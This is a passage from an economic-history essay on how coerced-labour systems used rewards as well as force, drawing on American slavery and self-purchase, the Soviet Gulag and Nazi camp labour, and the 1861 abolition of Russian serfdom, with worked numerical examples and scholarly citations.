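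Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, argues that uniform tasks also kept people from hiding their strength. If the owner had fitted each task to the person, everyone would have tried to look weak. People who really were weak suffered under this system, and Barzel thinks an owner interested only in profit might have let some of them die of exhaustion rather than lower the standard. Planters reduced the harm somewhat by classing people as quarter, half, three-quarter or full hands.

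It is hard to tell how much the free hours added to output. Morgan cites Olmsted, who saw women working by the day instead of by the task and covering only a quarter of the usual ground. But in the longer passage that Barzel quotes, Olmsted says the women had no fixed task partly because heavy rain had made the job harder in some places. The weather therefore probably accounts for some of the difference.

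Planters did well under the system. By one estimate, a late colonial rice plantation with forty slaves returned 25 percent a year, more than twice what the money could have earned elsewhere. Planters might have earned even more with gangs, as one rice expert argued in 1786. The planter James Henry Hammond tried to make his slaves, who were used to tasks, work in gangs, but he apparently failed because they resisted.

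Enslaved people used their free hours to grow corn and rice and to raise animals, and their owners often bought what they produced. Morgan found that one estate paid its slaves £124 over two years for 290 bushels of corn. After the Civil War, the federal government compensated loyal Southerners for supplies that Union troops had taken, and 89 former slaves in Liberty County, Georgia, won claims. They had asked for $357 on average. Fifty-three of them said they had lost horses, and 24 of those 53 had been field hands.

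The claimants were a tiny fraction of the county's slaves and may have been among the better off. But most former slaves who described whole plantations estimated that 15 to 20 percent of the people on them had horses, so such property was not limited to a few favorites. The property was seldom worth enough to buy freedom. An average slave cost about $800 in 1860, more than twice the average claim.

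### Cash for extra iron and tobacco

Ironmasters in Virginia used money more than free time. William Weaver, who ran several ironworks in the west of the state, paid his slaves for each ton of iron they made beyond a set amount, according to the Kirkus review of *Bond of Iron*, Charles Dew's history of the business. The Library of Virginia describes ledgers in which Weaver recorded payments to "negroes for overwork". The workers could take their pay in cash or in goods.

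Overwork pay was cheap because it covered only the extra output. If a forge worker owed one ton a week and made 1.2, Weaver got the first ton for the worker's keep and paid wages for 0.2. Force still backed the quota, but the worker could choose whether to make the extra iron. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), Dew concludes that overwork "acted to minimize the use of force" at Weaver's Buffalo Forge, and that the workers used the system to improve their own lives. Fenoaltea's theory predicts rewards for skilled work such as ironmaking.

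Tobacco manufacturers also paid for extra work. One said that almost every slave in his plant made at least $5 a month and some made up to $28 (Moes, 1960, *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South*). At the Tredegar Iron Works in Richmond, a foreman named Emanuel Quivers earned $1.25 a day and bought himself, his wife and four children within four years. If he worked 300 days a year, he earned $1,500 in that time, or $250 for each person he freed, so he must have paid low prices or had other income.

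### Workers who hired themselves out

Many owners in southern towns rented their slaves to other employers for an agreed sum, and the employers often paid the workers extra for good performance. But an employer who rented a worker had little reason to protect that worker's health. In 1845 the politician John C. Calhoun warned his son-in-law of this, as Dew (1974) recounts in *Disciplining Slave Ironworkers in the Antebellum South*. Calhoun was worried enough to offer to buy the slaves himself if no decent master could be found.

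Some owners instead let people hire themselves out. A carpenter might owe his owner $10 a month, find his own jobs and pay for his own food. If he earned $18, he would keep $8. Any extra dollar he earned was his, so the owner did not need to know how hard he worked. Moes says that owners did this with artisans they could not supervise, and that the practice survived laws against it, which white workers had demanded to keep out competition. According to Barzel, most slaves eagerly accepted such an arrangement when they had the chance.

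### Selling people their freedom

In Findlay's 1975 model of slavery, the slave can save the owner's payments to buy freedom. The prospect of freedom makes the slave work even when nobody is watching, so the owner can spend less on supervision.

Barzel begins with policing costs, the costs of finding out what a slave can do and then forcing the slave to do it. If these were zero, the owner could extract everything the slave was able to produce. Freedom would then cost so much that a slave who borrowed to buy it would have to work just as hard for life to repay the loan. In practice, owners could not force people to produce all they could. People who could keep the extra would produce it, and could then pay more for their freedom than the owner would have made by keeping them.

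Suppose an owner makes 60 a year from a man working under supervision. At 10 percent interest, the man's market price is about 600. The owner offers him freedom for 700 but still wants 60 a year in the meantime. The man works harder without supervision and puts everything left over toward the price.

| | Kept under supervision | Buying his freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's work | 130 | 210 |
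| Food and shelter | 50 | 50 |
| Supervision | 20 | 0 |
| The owner's usual income | 60 | 60 |
| Payment toward freedom | 0 | 100 |
| Owner's receipts over seven years | 420 | 1,120 |
| Market value of the man after seven years | 600 | 0 |
| **Owner's total** | **1,020** | **1,120** |

The owner gains 100, the difference between the price of freedom and the market price. The man pays the whole price with work that the owner was not getting before. If his output rose only to 160, he would need fourteen years instead of seven, but the owner would still gain 100. Interest would increase the gain, because the owner receives the installments before freeing the man.

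If the owner could have forced the full 210 out of the enslaved man without supervision, the man would have yielded 160 a year and been worth about 1,600, so selling him his freedom for 700 would have been a mistake. Selling freedom is therefore profitable when force leaves much of a person's ability unused.

John McDonogh's agreement with his slaves in Louisiana is the best-known real case. He gave them Saturday afternoons to work for themselves, and they used their savings to buy more of their week from him until all of it was theirs. About eighty of them sailed for Liberia in 1842. McDonogh wrote that they had become far more industrious, and that in about sixteen years they had earned him enough to buy twice as many people as he had freed. Moes takes this as evidence that other owners could have profited from similar agreements. But McDonogh was a philanthropist describing his own experiment,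 and there was no similar plantation without the agreement to compare it with.

Bodenhorn's *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia* offers broader evidence that owners freed more productive slaves at younger ages, even though those slaves were the most valuable to keep. He attributes this to their better prospects outside slavery, which gave them more reason to work toward buying their freedom. Height, sex and complexion most influenced the age at which people became free. Height may well reflect strength, but complexion could also matter because some owners freed their own children.

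### Prices that could not rise

Slaves who hoped to buy themselves had a reason to look like bad workers until the price was settled. Olmsted heard about a man in Virginia who should have earned the estate that owned him $150 a year. One year he earned it $18, and his medical care cost $45. The executor then offered him freedom for about $400. The man soon paid it off with overwork in a tobacco factory and some help from a free brother, so he had clearly been capable of earning the estate far more. The deal was good for the estate, but other slaves who heard of it might have worked badly to get a similar offer. Barzel suggests that owners announced they would never sell freedom partly for this reason, and an archdeacon in Barbados made the same argument against self-purchase.

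In Cuba, slaves could buy themselves by installments under a custom called coartación. Once a slave had made a down payment, neither the owner nor a later buyer could raise the agreed price. A slave whose price was fixed at 600 could then reveal an ability to earn 200 a year without making freedom more expensive. The owner received the installments and kept part of the slave's labor until the last payment. But the fixed price did not discourage slaves from hiding their ability before it was set.

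Roman slaves often paid for freedom out of a *peculium*, property that a slave managed as their own but that legally belonged to the master. *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome* describes agreements in which a slave would become free after paying money, performing services or settling accounts. Some of these conditions remained in force when the slave passed to a new owner, and people could go to court over them. This made the promise of freedom more believable, much as the fixed price did in Cuba.

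Roman owners could keep profiting after selling slaves their freedom, because many freed people still owed them services. In Greece, slaves seem to have paid more for their freedom than other buyers would have paid for them, as the model predicts. But those who bought themselves were probably better workers than average, so they would have fetched more in the market too.

### Why so few American owners sold freedom

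Moes argues that self-purchase was so profitable in Rome that slavery declined there once conquest stopped supplying new captives. Few slaves bought their freedom in the American South, which he blames on racial prejudice, hostility to free Black people, and laws that restricted manumission and, in the 1850s, banned it in Louisiana, Arkansas and Maryland. He also thinks that many owners did not realize that self-purchase was profitable.

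Barzel offers an explanation that is consistent with owners pursuing profit. A large free Black population would have made it easier for runaways to hide, so each owner who sold freedom made slavery harder to police for other owners. An owner could gain from a sale while slaveholders as a group lost, which would explain why they wanted laws against such sales.

Self-purchase was more common among people who did become free. In a partial census of Cincinnati in 1835, 476 of 1,129 former slaves had bought their own freedom. But Cincinnati was in a free state and probably attracted people who had managed to earn money.

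### What owners could take back

These rewards don't show that slavery was mild or that owners could have done without force. Low-country slaves had no legal title to their animals and crops. Joseph Bacon, a former slave, acknowledged that his property had legally been his master's, but said that a master who took such things "would have a hard time". Another man remembered that his master's heirs had wanted his hogs but hadn't dared to take them. Custom gave people's belongings some protection, but their families had much less. In 1856 the Reverend Charles Colcock Jones sold a field hand named Cassius together with his family. He then sent Cassius the $85 still in his account, including the money from the sale of his horse.

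Whipping was also part of the task system. Richard Mack, a former slave, said that after finishing his own task he helped others "so they wouldn't get whipped". Three men in the 1770s ran away after being punished for unfinished threshing. Workers had an incentive to work quickly both to earn a free afternoon and to avoid a possible beating for finishing late.

Most of the rewards also cost owners little. Planters let people farm spare land in their own time, and the merchant and planter Henry Laurens told an overseer to buy their produce at the lowest price they would accept. McDonogh's slaves paid for their own freedom with extra work. The payments also helped owners control their slaves. *Slave Traffick*, a study of South Carolina's cotton country, describes how planters took tight control of the slaves' loosely organized trade and policed illicit dealing with poor whites. One plantation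 manager sold flour to slaves below cost so that they would buy it instead of whiskey. An owner can also threaten to confiscate a worker's property, such as a horse, and so may need the whip less.

Prisoners in Soviet and Nazi camps also received bonuses, so rewards are compatible with extreme coercion. The American cases show that rewards could add to what owners got by force, but not what owners would have had to pay the same people if they had been free to leave. Weaver's forge workers could then have demanded wages for the first ton of iron as well as for the extra.

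## Camp records: the Soviet Gulag and Nazi forced labor

A state that runs labor camps controls its workers more completely than most planters did. It decides where they live, how much they eat and whether they ever leave, and it can arrest replacements instead of buying them. If force alone could make people productive, it should have done so in the Soviet and Nazi camps, both of which left administrative records. But the officials who wrote those records often had reasons to exaggerate, and many of the workers were starving.

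### Norilsk, a favored camp

Prisoners of the Gulag, the Soviet camp system, built and ran a nickel complex at Norilsk in Arctic Siberia. The site housed a third of a million prisoners between 1935 and 1953, according to Ertz in *Building Norilsk*. Winter temperatures there fall to minus 45 degrees Fahrenheit, and the sun disappears for months. In *Coercion versus Motivation*, Borodkin and Ertz used the camp's files and former prisoners' memoirs to work out how its managers got people to work. Their study appears in a volume edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev, which draws on central and local Soviet archives, according to Gregory's introduction.

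Norilsk had a high priority because industry and the military needed its metals. Doctors examined prisoners before transport and kept back those too weak for the Arctic. In 1942 and 1943 an average of 5.5 percent of Norilsk's prisoners died each year, compared with 25 percent across all camps. Ertz (2007), in *Forced Labour in Noril'sk*, calls the camp atypical but "ideal", because officials there put the economic use of prisoners ahead of punishing them. Norilsk's results therefore probably overstate how well the Gulag as a whole performed.

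The camp could easily lengthen working time because it controlled the prisoners. In 1942, prisoners in production and construction worked 349 days on average, about 10 percent more than planned. A rule against outdoor work in extreme weather should have stopped work on at least 33 days a year, but the camp recorded an average of only two idle days per worker in 1947. Prisoners who worked indoors or underground lowered that average, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

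It is much harder to tell how much prisoners did in those hours. Norilsk used the same output norms as civilian industry, despite the climate. In 1943, 18 percent of prisoners and 32 percent of free workers counted as Stakhanovites, the Soviet title for workers who greatly exceeded their norms. This suggests prisoners produced less, but they also had the worst jobs. In construction, 30 percent of free workers held engineering or technical posts, compared with 3 to 5 percent of prisoners.

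Across the whole camp system, between 26 and 28 percent of prisoners on piecework missed their targets in 1951 and 1952, as Khlevnyuk reports in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*. Here too, we can learn little about forced labor unless we know how many free workers missed the same targets.

### Paying prisoners in food

Soviet camps gave more food to prisoners who exceeded the norm and less to those who fell short. In 1937, Norilsk's managers cut 400 grams of bread from the basic daily allotment and handed it out as "bonus bread" in place of cash, so the bonuses cost the camp nothing.

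Cutting a worker's rations makes him less able to meet the norm the next day, a drawback that most punishments in the formal models lack. A man who misses the norm because he is weak gets less food, becomes weaker and misses it by more. Borodkin and Ertz found that managers had to use the penalty cautiously for this reason, and that dysentery and tuberculosis often followed ration cuts at Norilsk. The camp also fed many prisoners according to their work brigade's output, which gave brigade members a reason to help a weak colleague but also to drive him harder.

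By 1943, Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Occupational Physiology had run preliminary experiments in which Soviet prisoners of war received larger rations. Their output rose proportionately more than their food, according to Spoerer (2020) in *Did Firms Profit from Concentration Camp Labour?*. A likely reason is that people use most of a small ration to stay alive. If a prisoner gets 2,000 calories and needs 1,600 to survive, 400 are left for work. Raising the ration by a fifth, to 2,400, would double the calories left for work.

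### Paying prisoners in time

Until 1939, Soviet prisoners could shorten their sentences through work. Lavrenty Beria, head of the ministry that ran the camps (the NKVD), then abolished these credits because the best prisoners were leaving after a half or a third of their terms. Instead, he promised good workers better food and cash bonuses, and threatened harsher punishment for those who refused to work.

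Beria's objection made some economic sense. Suppose a prisoner produces 100 a day and costs 60 in food and guards, so the camp gains 40 a day for the six years left of his sentence. If credits would free him after three years, the camp must gain 80 a day to break even, which requires his output to rise by 40 percent. The rise could be smaller if the camp could replace him with a new prisoner at no cost, or if he stayed on after his release.

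Many "free" workers stayed at Norilsk because they had no choice. Of the 25,000 there in 1950, 15,000 were former convicts and about 5,000 were exiles or special settlers, people the state had deported to remote areas. Many of the former prisoners could not legally leave the town, and they did not receive the bonuses for Arctic work that newcomers got.

After the war, camp officials asked the government to bring the credits back, although this would worsen their labor shortage. By September 1950, camps holding more than 27 percent of all prisoners used them. Norilsk's managers complained that their first scale required superhuman effort in Arctic conditions and proposed a more generous one. A miner would receive 1.5 days of credit for each day worked if he met the monthly norm, and 3 days if he exceeded it by at least 21 percent. The director put this scale into practice before Moscow approved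 it.

### Paying prisoners in money

Norilsk's prisoners could also earn cash bonuses, but before 1950 these averaged no more than about two rubles a day. Managers under pressure to cut costs often skimped on bonuses. In 1942 an imprisoned engineer, A. A. Gayevsky, proposed an improvement that saved 185,100 rubles. He received 100 rubles and the right to eat engineers' meals, and he seems to have valued the meals more.

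In 1950 the Soviet government introduced wages at most camps, including Norilsk. By 1952 prisoners there received an average of about 225 rubles a month after deductions for food and clothing, roughly 15 percent of the pay for comparable civilian jobs. Nearly 5,000 prisoners got more than 500 rubles, while over 8,000 got less than 75, so good work could raise a prisoner's income substantially.

A 1952 inspection report called wages a "major incentive" for most of Norilsk's prisoners, and the camp's deputy director wrote that prisoners, especially skilled ones, now worked much more efficiently. Neither statement includes output figures from before and after wages were introduced, and ministry officials had a reason to report success because the ministry had pressed for wages. Their requests for wages are better evidence than their later praise, because they spent years asking for permission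 to reward prisoners when they could already starve them, isolate them or prosecute them for refusing to work. Borodkin and Ertz (2005), in *Forced Labour and the Need for Motivation*, describe the same mixture of force and material rewards across the camp system.

### Cheap gold and unfinished railroads

Camp products often looked cheap. Khlevnyuk reports in *The Economy of the Gulag* that in 1939 the government valued camp gold at 6.9 rubles a gram and gold from civilian enterprises at 15.3 to 16.7 rubles. Camp tin was about a third cheaper than civilian tin.

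Most of the camp gold came from Kolyma in the far northeast, where managers mined the richest deposits first. A cubic meter of sand there held 19 to 27 grams of gold between 1935 and 1938, but only about 7 in 1946 and 1947. A mine with 20 grams per cubic meter can produce gold at less than half the cost of a mine with 9, even if its workers wash no more sand. The low price of camp gold is therefore poor evidence that prisoners worked well.

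Prisoners also had less use of machinery than civilian workers. Khlevnyuk gives two different figures for the share of timber that camps hauled mechanically in 1939, 67 and 24 percent, but even the higher one is well below the 90 percent or more at the civilian timber ministry. An inspection in early 1940 found that the camps were using their excavators at 40 percent of capacity and their tractors at 11 percent. Skilled operators and repairs were hard to get, and managers found it easier to have more prisoners dig by hand. This lowered output per prisoner, regardless of how hard the prisoners worked.

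Reported output was also unreliable, because both prisoners and their bosses padded it. Prisoners called this *tufta*, and it could save their lives when food depended on meeting the quota. Bosses needed to show they had fulfilled the plan. Padding was especially easy in construction, because the government paid for many camp projects according to actual spending, without plans or estimates.

Some of the real output was useless, which a count of the earth each prisoner moved would not show. More than 100,000 prisoners at a time worked on the White Sea–Baltic Canal, but ships used only 44 percent of its capacity in 1940 and 20 percent in 1950. By 1938, work had begun and then stopped on about 5,000 kilometers of the country's railroads, more than the entire growth of the network between 1933 and 1939. Prisoners had built a substantial part of these "dead roads". Khlevnyuk argues that because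 prison labor was cheap and easy to move, it was easy to begin projects without working out whether anyone needed them.

Other historians have defended the Gulag as a harsh but necessary means of industrializing, because it could quickly move workers to places where free people would not go. Norilsk is the strongest case for this view, since Soviet industry needed its nickel. In the late 1940s, newcomers who signed a three-year contract there got double pay, further raises and a six-month paid vacation. If an ordinary wage was 1,000 rubles, the employer paid a free worker at least 2,000. A prisoner who did half as much work was therefore no more expensive for the same output, as long as food, shelter and guards cost less than 1,000. But Khlevnyuk estimates that forced workers made up only about 7 percent of the labor in industry, construction and transportation in 1950, and many of them were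 building things the country didn't need.

By early 1950, the ministry was relying more on free workers, who made up 39 percent of its production and construction workforce. In January 1951 its minister asked to release 6,000 prisoners early to work as free employees on two hydroelectric dams, because the projects lacked machine operators. Guards were also in short supply, and many camps let prisoners walk to work without them.

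Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, Beria had handed the ministry's enterprises to civilian ministries. The government also canceled projects estimated to cost 49 billion rubles, nearly half of the ministry's construction program, and released about a million of the 2.5 million prisoners. Khlevnyuk takes these decisions, together with the earlier requests for credits and wages, as evidence that the leadership knew forced labor was inefficient. This is plausible, but the decisions could also be explained by rebellions in the camps and by the state's inability to afford all the construction it had begun. Their speed suggests that officials no longer believed the camps were worth their cost, but it is not evidence of what officials thought about prisoners' productivity.

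### What German firms paid and what they got

Spoerer's *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* lists three groups that Nazi Germany forced to work: foreign civilians who could not go home, prisoners of war, and camp prisoners, mostly from concentration camps. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, began renting prisoners to arms firms on a large scale in late 1942. The number of prisoners rose from 110,000 in late summer 1942 to 714,000 in January 1945, according to Buggeln's *Were Concentration Camp Prisoners Slaves?* (2008).

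By 1944 firms paid 6 Reichsmarks (RM) a day for a skilled prisoner and 4 RM for an unskilled or female prisoner. Spoerer points out that whether this was cheap, as many historians have said, depends on how much the prisoner produced. He compared these rates with German hourly wages to find the productivity at which prisoners and German workers cost the same for the same output, then collected estimates of actual productivity. The table converts his hourly figures to an 11-hour day. The last column uses the midpoint of each estimate to show what the firm gained or lost compared with paying Germans for the same work.

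| Work | German wage for 11 hours (RM) | Rent for a prisoner (RM) | Break-even productivity | Estimated productivity | Gain or loss per day (RM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metalworking, skilled | 13.3 | 6 | 45% | about 50% | +0.7 |
| Metalworking, semi-skilled | 11.1 | 4 | 36% | about 50% | +1.6 |
| Metalworking, unskilled | 8.7 | 4 | 46% | about 40% | −0.5 |
| Electrical industry, women | 6.9 | 4 | 58% | above break-even | gain |
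| Construction, masons | 10.2 | 6 | 59% | about 33% | −2.6 |
| Construction, civil engineering laborers | 7.5 | 4 | 53% | about 33% | −1.5 |

Most prisoners did unskilled or construction work, so Spoerer concludes that on average they were no cheaper than German workers, or only slightly cheaper. Productivity estimates are rough. Most historians put prisoners in production at 40 to 60 percent of the German level, but some put them as low as 20 percent. The calculation also leaves out what firms spent on barracks and extra food, and the benefits they paid to Germans.

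The women's results were better partly because the SS generally treated them less cruelly than it treated the men. According to a report from Hamburg in the summer of 1944, quoted in *Building to Death* (2009), 500 foreign women prisoners with 11 guards were more productive than the same number of German workers because they worked longer hours and missed fewer days. They may still have done less work per hour. For example, a prisoner working 66 hours a week at 80 percent of the German pace would produce about 6 percent more than a German working 50 hours.

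Hunger, disease and lack of training all reduced prisoners' output, so none of these percentages isolates the effect of threats on effort. A free worker on the same rations would also have produced much less. The gap between factories and building sites also has several possible causes. In the subcamps of Mauthausen, a concentration camp in Austria, 5 percent of prisoners in production squads died, compared with 30 percent in construction squads. Fenoaltea's theory predicts better treatment where work needs care, but factory workers were also indoors, and a firm that had trained them lost that investment when they died.

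Some firms also tried rewards. The chemical company IG Farben was among the first to do so, and prisoners at Heinkel and Volkswagen received camp money for good performance. The SS apparently did not object.

### The firm, the camp and the state

Firms wanted prisoner labor even though it was not especially cheap. Spoerer found 18 well-documented cases in which private firms took the initiative in obtaining prisoners, and only one in which the authorities probably forced a firm to accept them. Firms that had been pressured would have had good reason to keep documents proving it, so the shortage of such documents suggests that pressure was uncommon. But Spoerer acknowledges that cases in which firms sought prisoners are more likely to be published, because historians are interested in exposing guilty firms.

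The comparison with German wages was also hypothetical by 1944, because there were hardly any German workers left to hire and a wage freeze stopped firms from bidding for them. A prisoner at 40 percent productivity could be worth more than the rent if a machine would otherwise stand idle. By then, many firms cared less about cash, which was losing its value, than about keeping their plants and skilled staff together until the war ended. Some also had contracts that paid their costs plus a percentage, which gave them less reason to keep labor costs down.

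The rent that firms paid for prisoners went to the German state, not the SS. SS leaders expected to gain power by supplying prisoners to the arms industry, and their own attempt to build a business empire had largely failed. This arrangement affected how guards behaved. A planter employed his overseers and could give them a share of the profits, but camp guards answered to the SS, which had trained them to treat prisoners as enemies. A guard who crippled a trained machinist cost the firm money and lost nothing himself. According to Buggeln, firms seldom asked the SS to treat prisoners better, though they often succeeded when they did.

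The state received the rent and the weapons, but it also bore most of the cost of guarding prisoners. One guard usually watched about ten prisoners. If prisoners worked at half the German rate, ten did the work of five Germans, so the net gain was four workers if the guard could otherwise have worked in a factory. A few sites especially important to the war had one guard for every two prisoners, who at that rate only replaced the work their guard could have done.

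Miller (2015) argues that the Gulag contributed to Stalin's investment funds mainly by lowering the wage the state had to pay free workers. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the camps would then have been "guns" used against the whole workforce, and could have paid for themselves even if prisoners produced little. But Gregory and Harrison (2004), in *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism*, doubt that coercion increased investment at all. They argue that it made officials more likely to misallocate workers and capital, and that Soviet economic performance improved once Stalin's successors reduced it. Many other things changed after 1953, so this improvement is only weak evidence that coercion had hurt the economy.

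### When lives cost the camp nothing

Even young prisoners on construction sites in the German subcamps often survived for less than half a year. This high mortality does not prove that killing was the purpose of the work, because a camp run only for profit could also work people to death if it got replacements for free. In *Slave Labor in Nazi Concentration Camps*, Buggeln disputes "extermination through labor" as a general account of the camps, although the regime set out to murder Jews, Roma and Sinti.

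In the following invented example, a free worker would produce 10 a day.

| | Adequate rations | Starvation rations |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a prisoner's daily work | 5 | 4 |
| Food, shelter and guards per day | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Profit per day** | **1** | **1.5** |
| Days until the prisoner dies or is too weak to work | 3,650 | 200 |
| Profit over that time | 3,650 | 300 |
| Profit if the owner paid 1,000 for the worker | 2,650 | −700 |

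Starving workers would ruin an owner who had to buy them. A camp that can replace each dead prisoner the next day earns 50 percent more by starving its prisoners, even though they do only 40 percent as much work as free workers. The camp's accounts omit what the country loses, which is the other 60 percent of each prisoner's work from the day of arrest and, once the prisoner dies after 200 days, everything that person would have gone on to produce.

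## What happened to farm output when serfdom ended in Russia and Eastern Europe

Most Russian serfs had a house, a family and land to farm, so they lived far better than Gulag prisoners. Their lords did not have to feed them, but replacing them cost money. In 1861 the government freed the serfs throughout European Russia except in the Baltic provinces, where it had freed them decades earlier. Some provinces had many serfs and others almost none, so economists can compare how harvests changed in each group after emancipation.

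### Labor dues and quitrent

Serfs owed their lords either labor or payment. Under labor dues, they worked the lord's own fields for part of the week. Under quitrent, they paid the lord in money or goods and had more say over how they earned it. The lord could set the form and amount of these obligations almost at will. He could also buy, sell and lease serfs, although the law limited sales without land.

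Labor service and quitrent give a serf different reasons to work. Suppose an extra hour of careful plowing adds two units of grain to the harvest, and the serf would give up one unit to avoid it. He will do it on his own plot, but on the lord's land he gets none of the grain, so he will do it only if someone is watching. Quitrent avoids this problem because the serf keeps whatever he produces beyond the payment.

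Historians have traditionally held that quitrent encouraged trade and growth while labor dues restricted both. Alessandro Stanziani disputes this in *Bondage*, using estate archives to argue that estates sold more of their produce as labor dues increased. This shows that labor dues were compatible with markets, but an estate can sell more grain by making its serfs work more days, even if they work badly each day.

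### How a lord's power to raise dues discourages work

Quitrent also has a weakness, because the lord can raise it. This creates the same ratchet effect that gave cotton pickers a reason to hide their speed.

In an invented example, a household owes its lord 40 units of grain a year. Ordinary work yields 100 units and careful work yields 120, but the household would give up 8 units to avoid the extra effort. The lord cannot tell which households have soil good enough to yield 120, so he leaves the dues at 40 until he sees a harvest of 120, and then raises them to 60. The table shows the grain the household keeps, minus 8 units for each year of careful work.

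| | Household, year 1 | Household, year 2 | Household, total | Lord, total | Harvest, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work in both years, dues rise to 60 | 72 | 52 | 124 | 100 | 240 |
| Ordinary work in year 1, careful work in year 2 | 60 | 72 | 132 | 80 | 220 |
| Careful work in both years, dues fixed at 45 | 67 | 67 | 134 | 90 | 240 |

The household does best to hold back in the first year. It can safely work carefully in the second only because the example has no third year in which the lord could raise the dues. Real households had no final year. A household that revealed its ability would gain 12 once, and would then be left with 52 a year instead of the 60 it would have had by continuing to hide it.

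If the lord offered to fix the dues at 45 for both years, he and the household would both gain, provided the household believed him. If it expects him to demand 60 after the first large harvest, the offer is worth only 119 to it, and it will hold back as before. A lord who can change the terms whenever he likes therefore has trouble making such a promise believable, even though it would profit him.

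### Harvests, factories and height after 1861

Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, assembled records from 46 provinces to measure the effects of abolition. In 1858 serfs made up an average of 45 percent of a province's rural population, but the share was 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk and 83 percent in Mogilev. Most of the other peasants lived on state land and paid fixed taxes and rents.

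Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in yields instead of levels. Suppose yields rise by 0.8 grains per grain sown in a province where 80 percent of peasants were serfs, and by 0.3 in one where 20 percent were. Good weather across the country would have raised yields in both, so it cannot explain the additional 0.5. If the two provinces would otherwise have changed in the same way, the 0.5 is the effect of freeing an additional 60 percent of the peasants. Markevich and Zhuravskaya also allowed each province its own long-run trend in yields, since soils and climates differ across Russia.

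Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate that abolishing serfdom raised value added by 16 percent in agriculture and 37 percent in industry, and GDP by 17.7 percent, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *This land is my land* (2018). In their 2017 working paper, they estimate that it raised grain yields by 16.5 percent in an average province, as much as Russian yields normally rose in 39 years. Even so, the provinces with many serfs only partly caught up with the others.

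Markevich and Zhuravskaya found no sign that provinces with many serfs were pulling ahead before the 1861 reform, which makes it less likely that those provinces would have improved without it. They also used differences in serfdom that dated from 1764, when Catherine the Great confiscated the Orthodox Church's lands and the serfs on them. The state seldom passed these lands on to nobles, so provinces with many monasteries had fewer private serfs a century later, for reasons that probably had little to do with farming in the 1860s. Estimates of the reform's effect based on these differences were at least as large as the original ones.

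Yields in provinces with many serfs dipped slightly just before 1861, perhaps because people expected the reform and farming became disorganized. Some of the early gain may therefore have been a recovery, but that would not explain why yields kept rising in the 1870s.

The measure of farm productivity is also narrow. It is the harvest divided by the seed, so it would rise if peasants simply worked more hours. But Markevich and Zhuravskaya cite two historians' estimates suggesting that the average household worked fewer days after abolition, and that a given area took about as long to cultivate in the 1890s as in the 1850s. Former serfs also did not plow noticeably more land.

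The industrial figure is less secure because it rests on only eight years of data. In the working paper, the simple comparison gave a rise of less than 50%, while in the comparison based on monasteries the figure roughly tripled. Markevich and Zhuravskaya suggest that industry gained most where land was in demand, which is also where monasteries had the most effect on who owned the peasants. Freedom could have helped industry by removing the risk of higher dues, which serfs who did craft work had faced just as farming serfs had, and by letting some serfs leave for better-paid jobs in towns.

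Markevich and Zhuravskaya measured nutrition by the height of army recruits, who were drafted at about age 21. Adult height depends heavily on food in the womb and the first three years of life, so men born shortly before and after 1861 can be compared. In the published paper, they estimated that people born to former serf families after emancipation grew 0.78 centimeters taller than they would have under serfdom. The estimate in the working paper was 1.35 centimeters, so the size of the gain depends considerably on the details of the calculation. A gain of 0.78 centimeters would correspond to about a fifth more income per person, based on the working paper's relationship between height and income in nineteenth-century Europe. But part of that income could have come from the lords, who could no longer raise dues, rather than from larger harvests.

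### Was it the end of the ratchet?

Three quarters of the rise in yields from emancipation came in the first decade after 1861. Schooling, better tools and improvements to the soil take longer to raise yields, but the law fixed peasants' dues at once. In the invented example, a household whose dues stay at 40 forever works carefully every year, and its harvest rises by a fifth in the first season. Markevich and Zhuravskaya therefore think the end of the ratchet effect was a likely cause of the early gains.

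Markevich and Zhuravskaya had no records of effort, so they tested indirectly whether serfs had hidden how much they could produce. Some lords had kept dues steady for years, which gave their serfs little reason to hide it. After 1861 lords and peasants had to sign charters that set the rent, and they agreed more easily where the charter only recorded an existing custom. The researchers therefore used the share of serfs who agreed to their charters as a sign of how common such customs had been. Yields rose significantly in the 25 provinces where fewer than about half had agreed, but not in the rest.

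The ratchet explanation predicts this, but an agreed charter could also be a sign of low dues or a mild lord. Serfs who had always had enough to eat and seldom feared a beating might have had less to gain from freedom.

A second test was based on what peasants planted. Each autumn they decided how much winter grain to sow and how much land to leave for summer grain. Winter crops fail more often in the cold, so it makes sense to sow less in cold years. After 1861, former serfs' choices followed temperatures more closely than before. They also seem to have sold more of whichever grain was more expensive on the Dutch market and kept the cheaper one for seed and food. This suggests that they were thinking harder about their farms, as we would also expect from Fenoaltea's distinction between effort and care. It is weaker evidence about the ratchet, since peasants might choose crops better simply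 because no lord was choosing for them.

Labor dues also ended in this period. The charters, which peasants and lords had to sign by 1863, replaced them with rent. A peasant who had spent half the week on his lord's fields could now keep what he grew in that time, after paying the rent. This could have raised yields even if no lord had ever raised his demands.

### Why the land settlement held yields back

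The serfs did not have to pay for their freedom, but they had to buy their land. Usually the state paid the lord 80 percent of the price and the peasants repaid the state over 49 years. The land went to the village commune instead of to individual households. Most communes were repartition communes, which could take strips of land from one family and give them to another to keep the division fair as families grew and shrank.

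Suppose that manuring a strip of land costs a family 10 rubles and adds 4 rubles to the value of the harvest in each of the next five years. A family that keeps the strip for all five years gets back 20 rubles. If it expects to lose the strip after two years, it expects to get back only 8, so it will not spread the manure. Repartition communes, which reassigned strips among families, had existed under serfdom too, but lords had limited their power, and the reform removed that limit.

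Markevich and Zhuravskaya separated the effect of this settlement from that of freedom by comparing land purchases that took place at different times between 1862 and 1882. Lords in debt to the state tended to delay, because the state would keep the purchase money to repay the loan, and the rents they would lose were higher than the interest they would save. Debt before 1861 therefore helps predict when the land changed hands. With this method, they found that the land reform canceled almost half of the gain from emancipation. Communes in which families kept their strips permanently did not suffer this loss.

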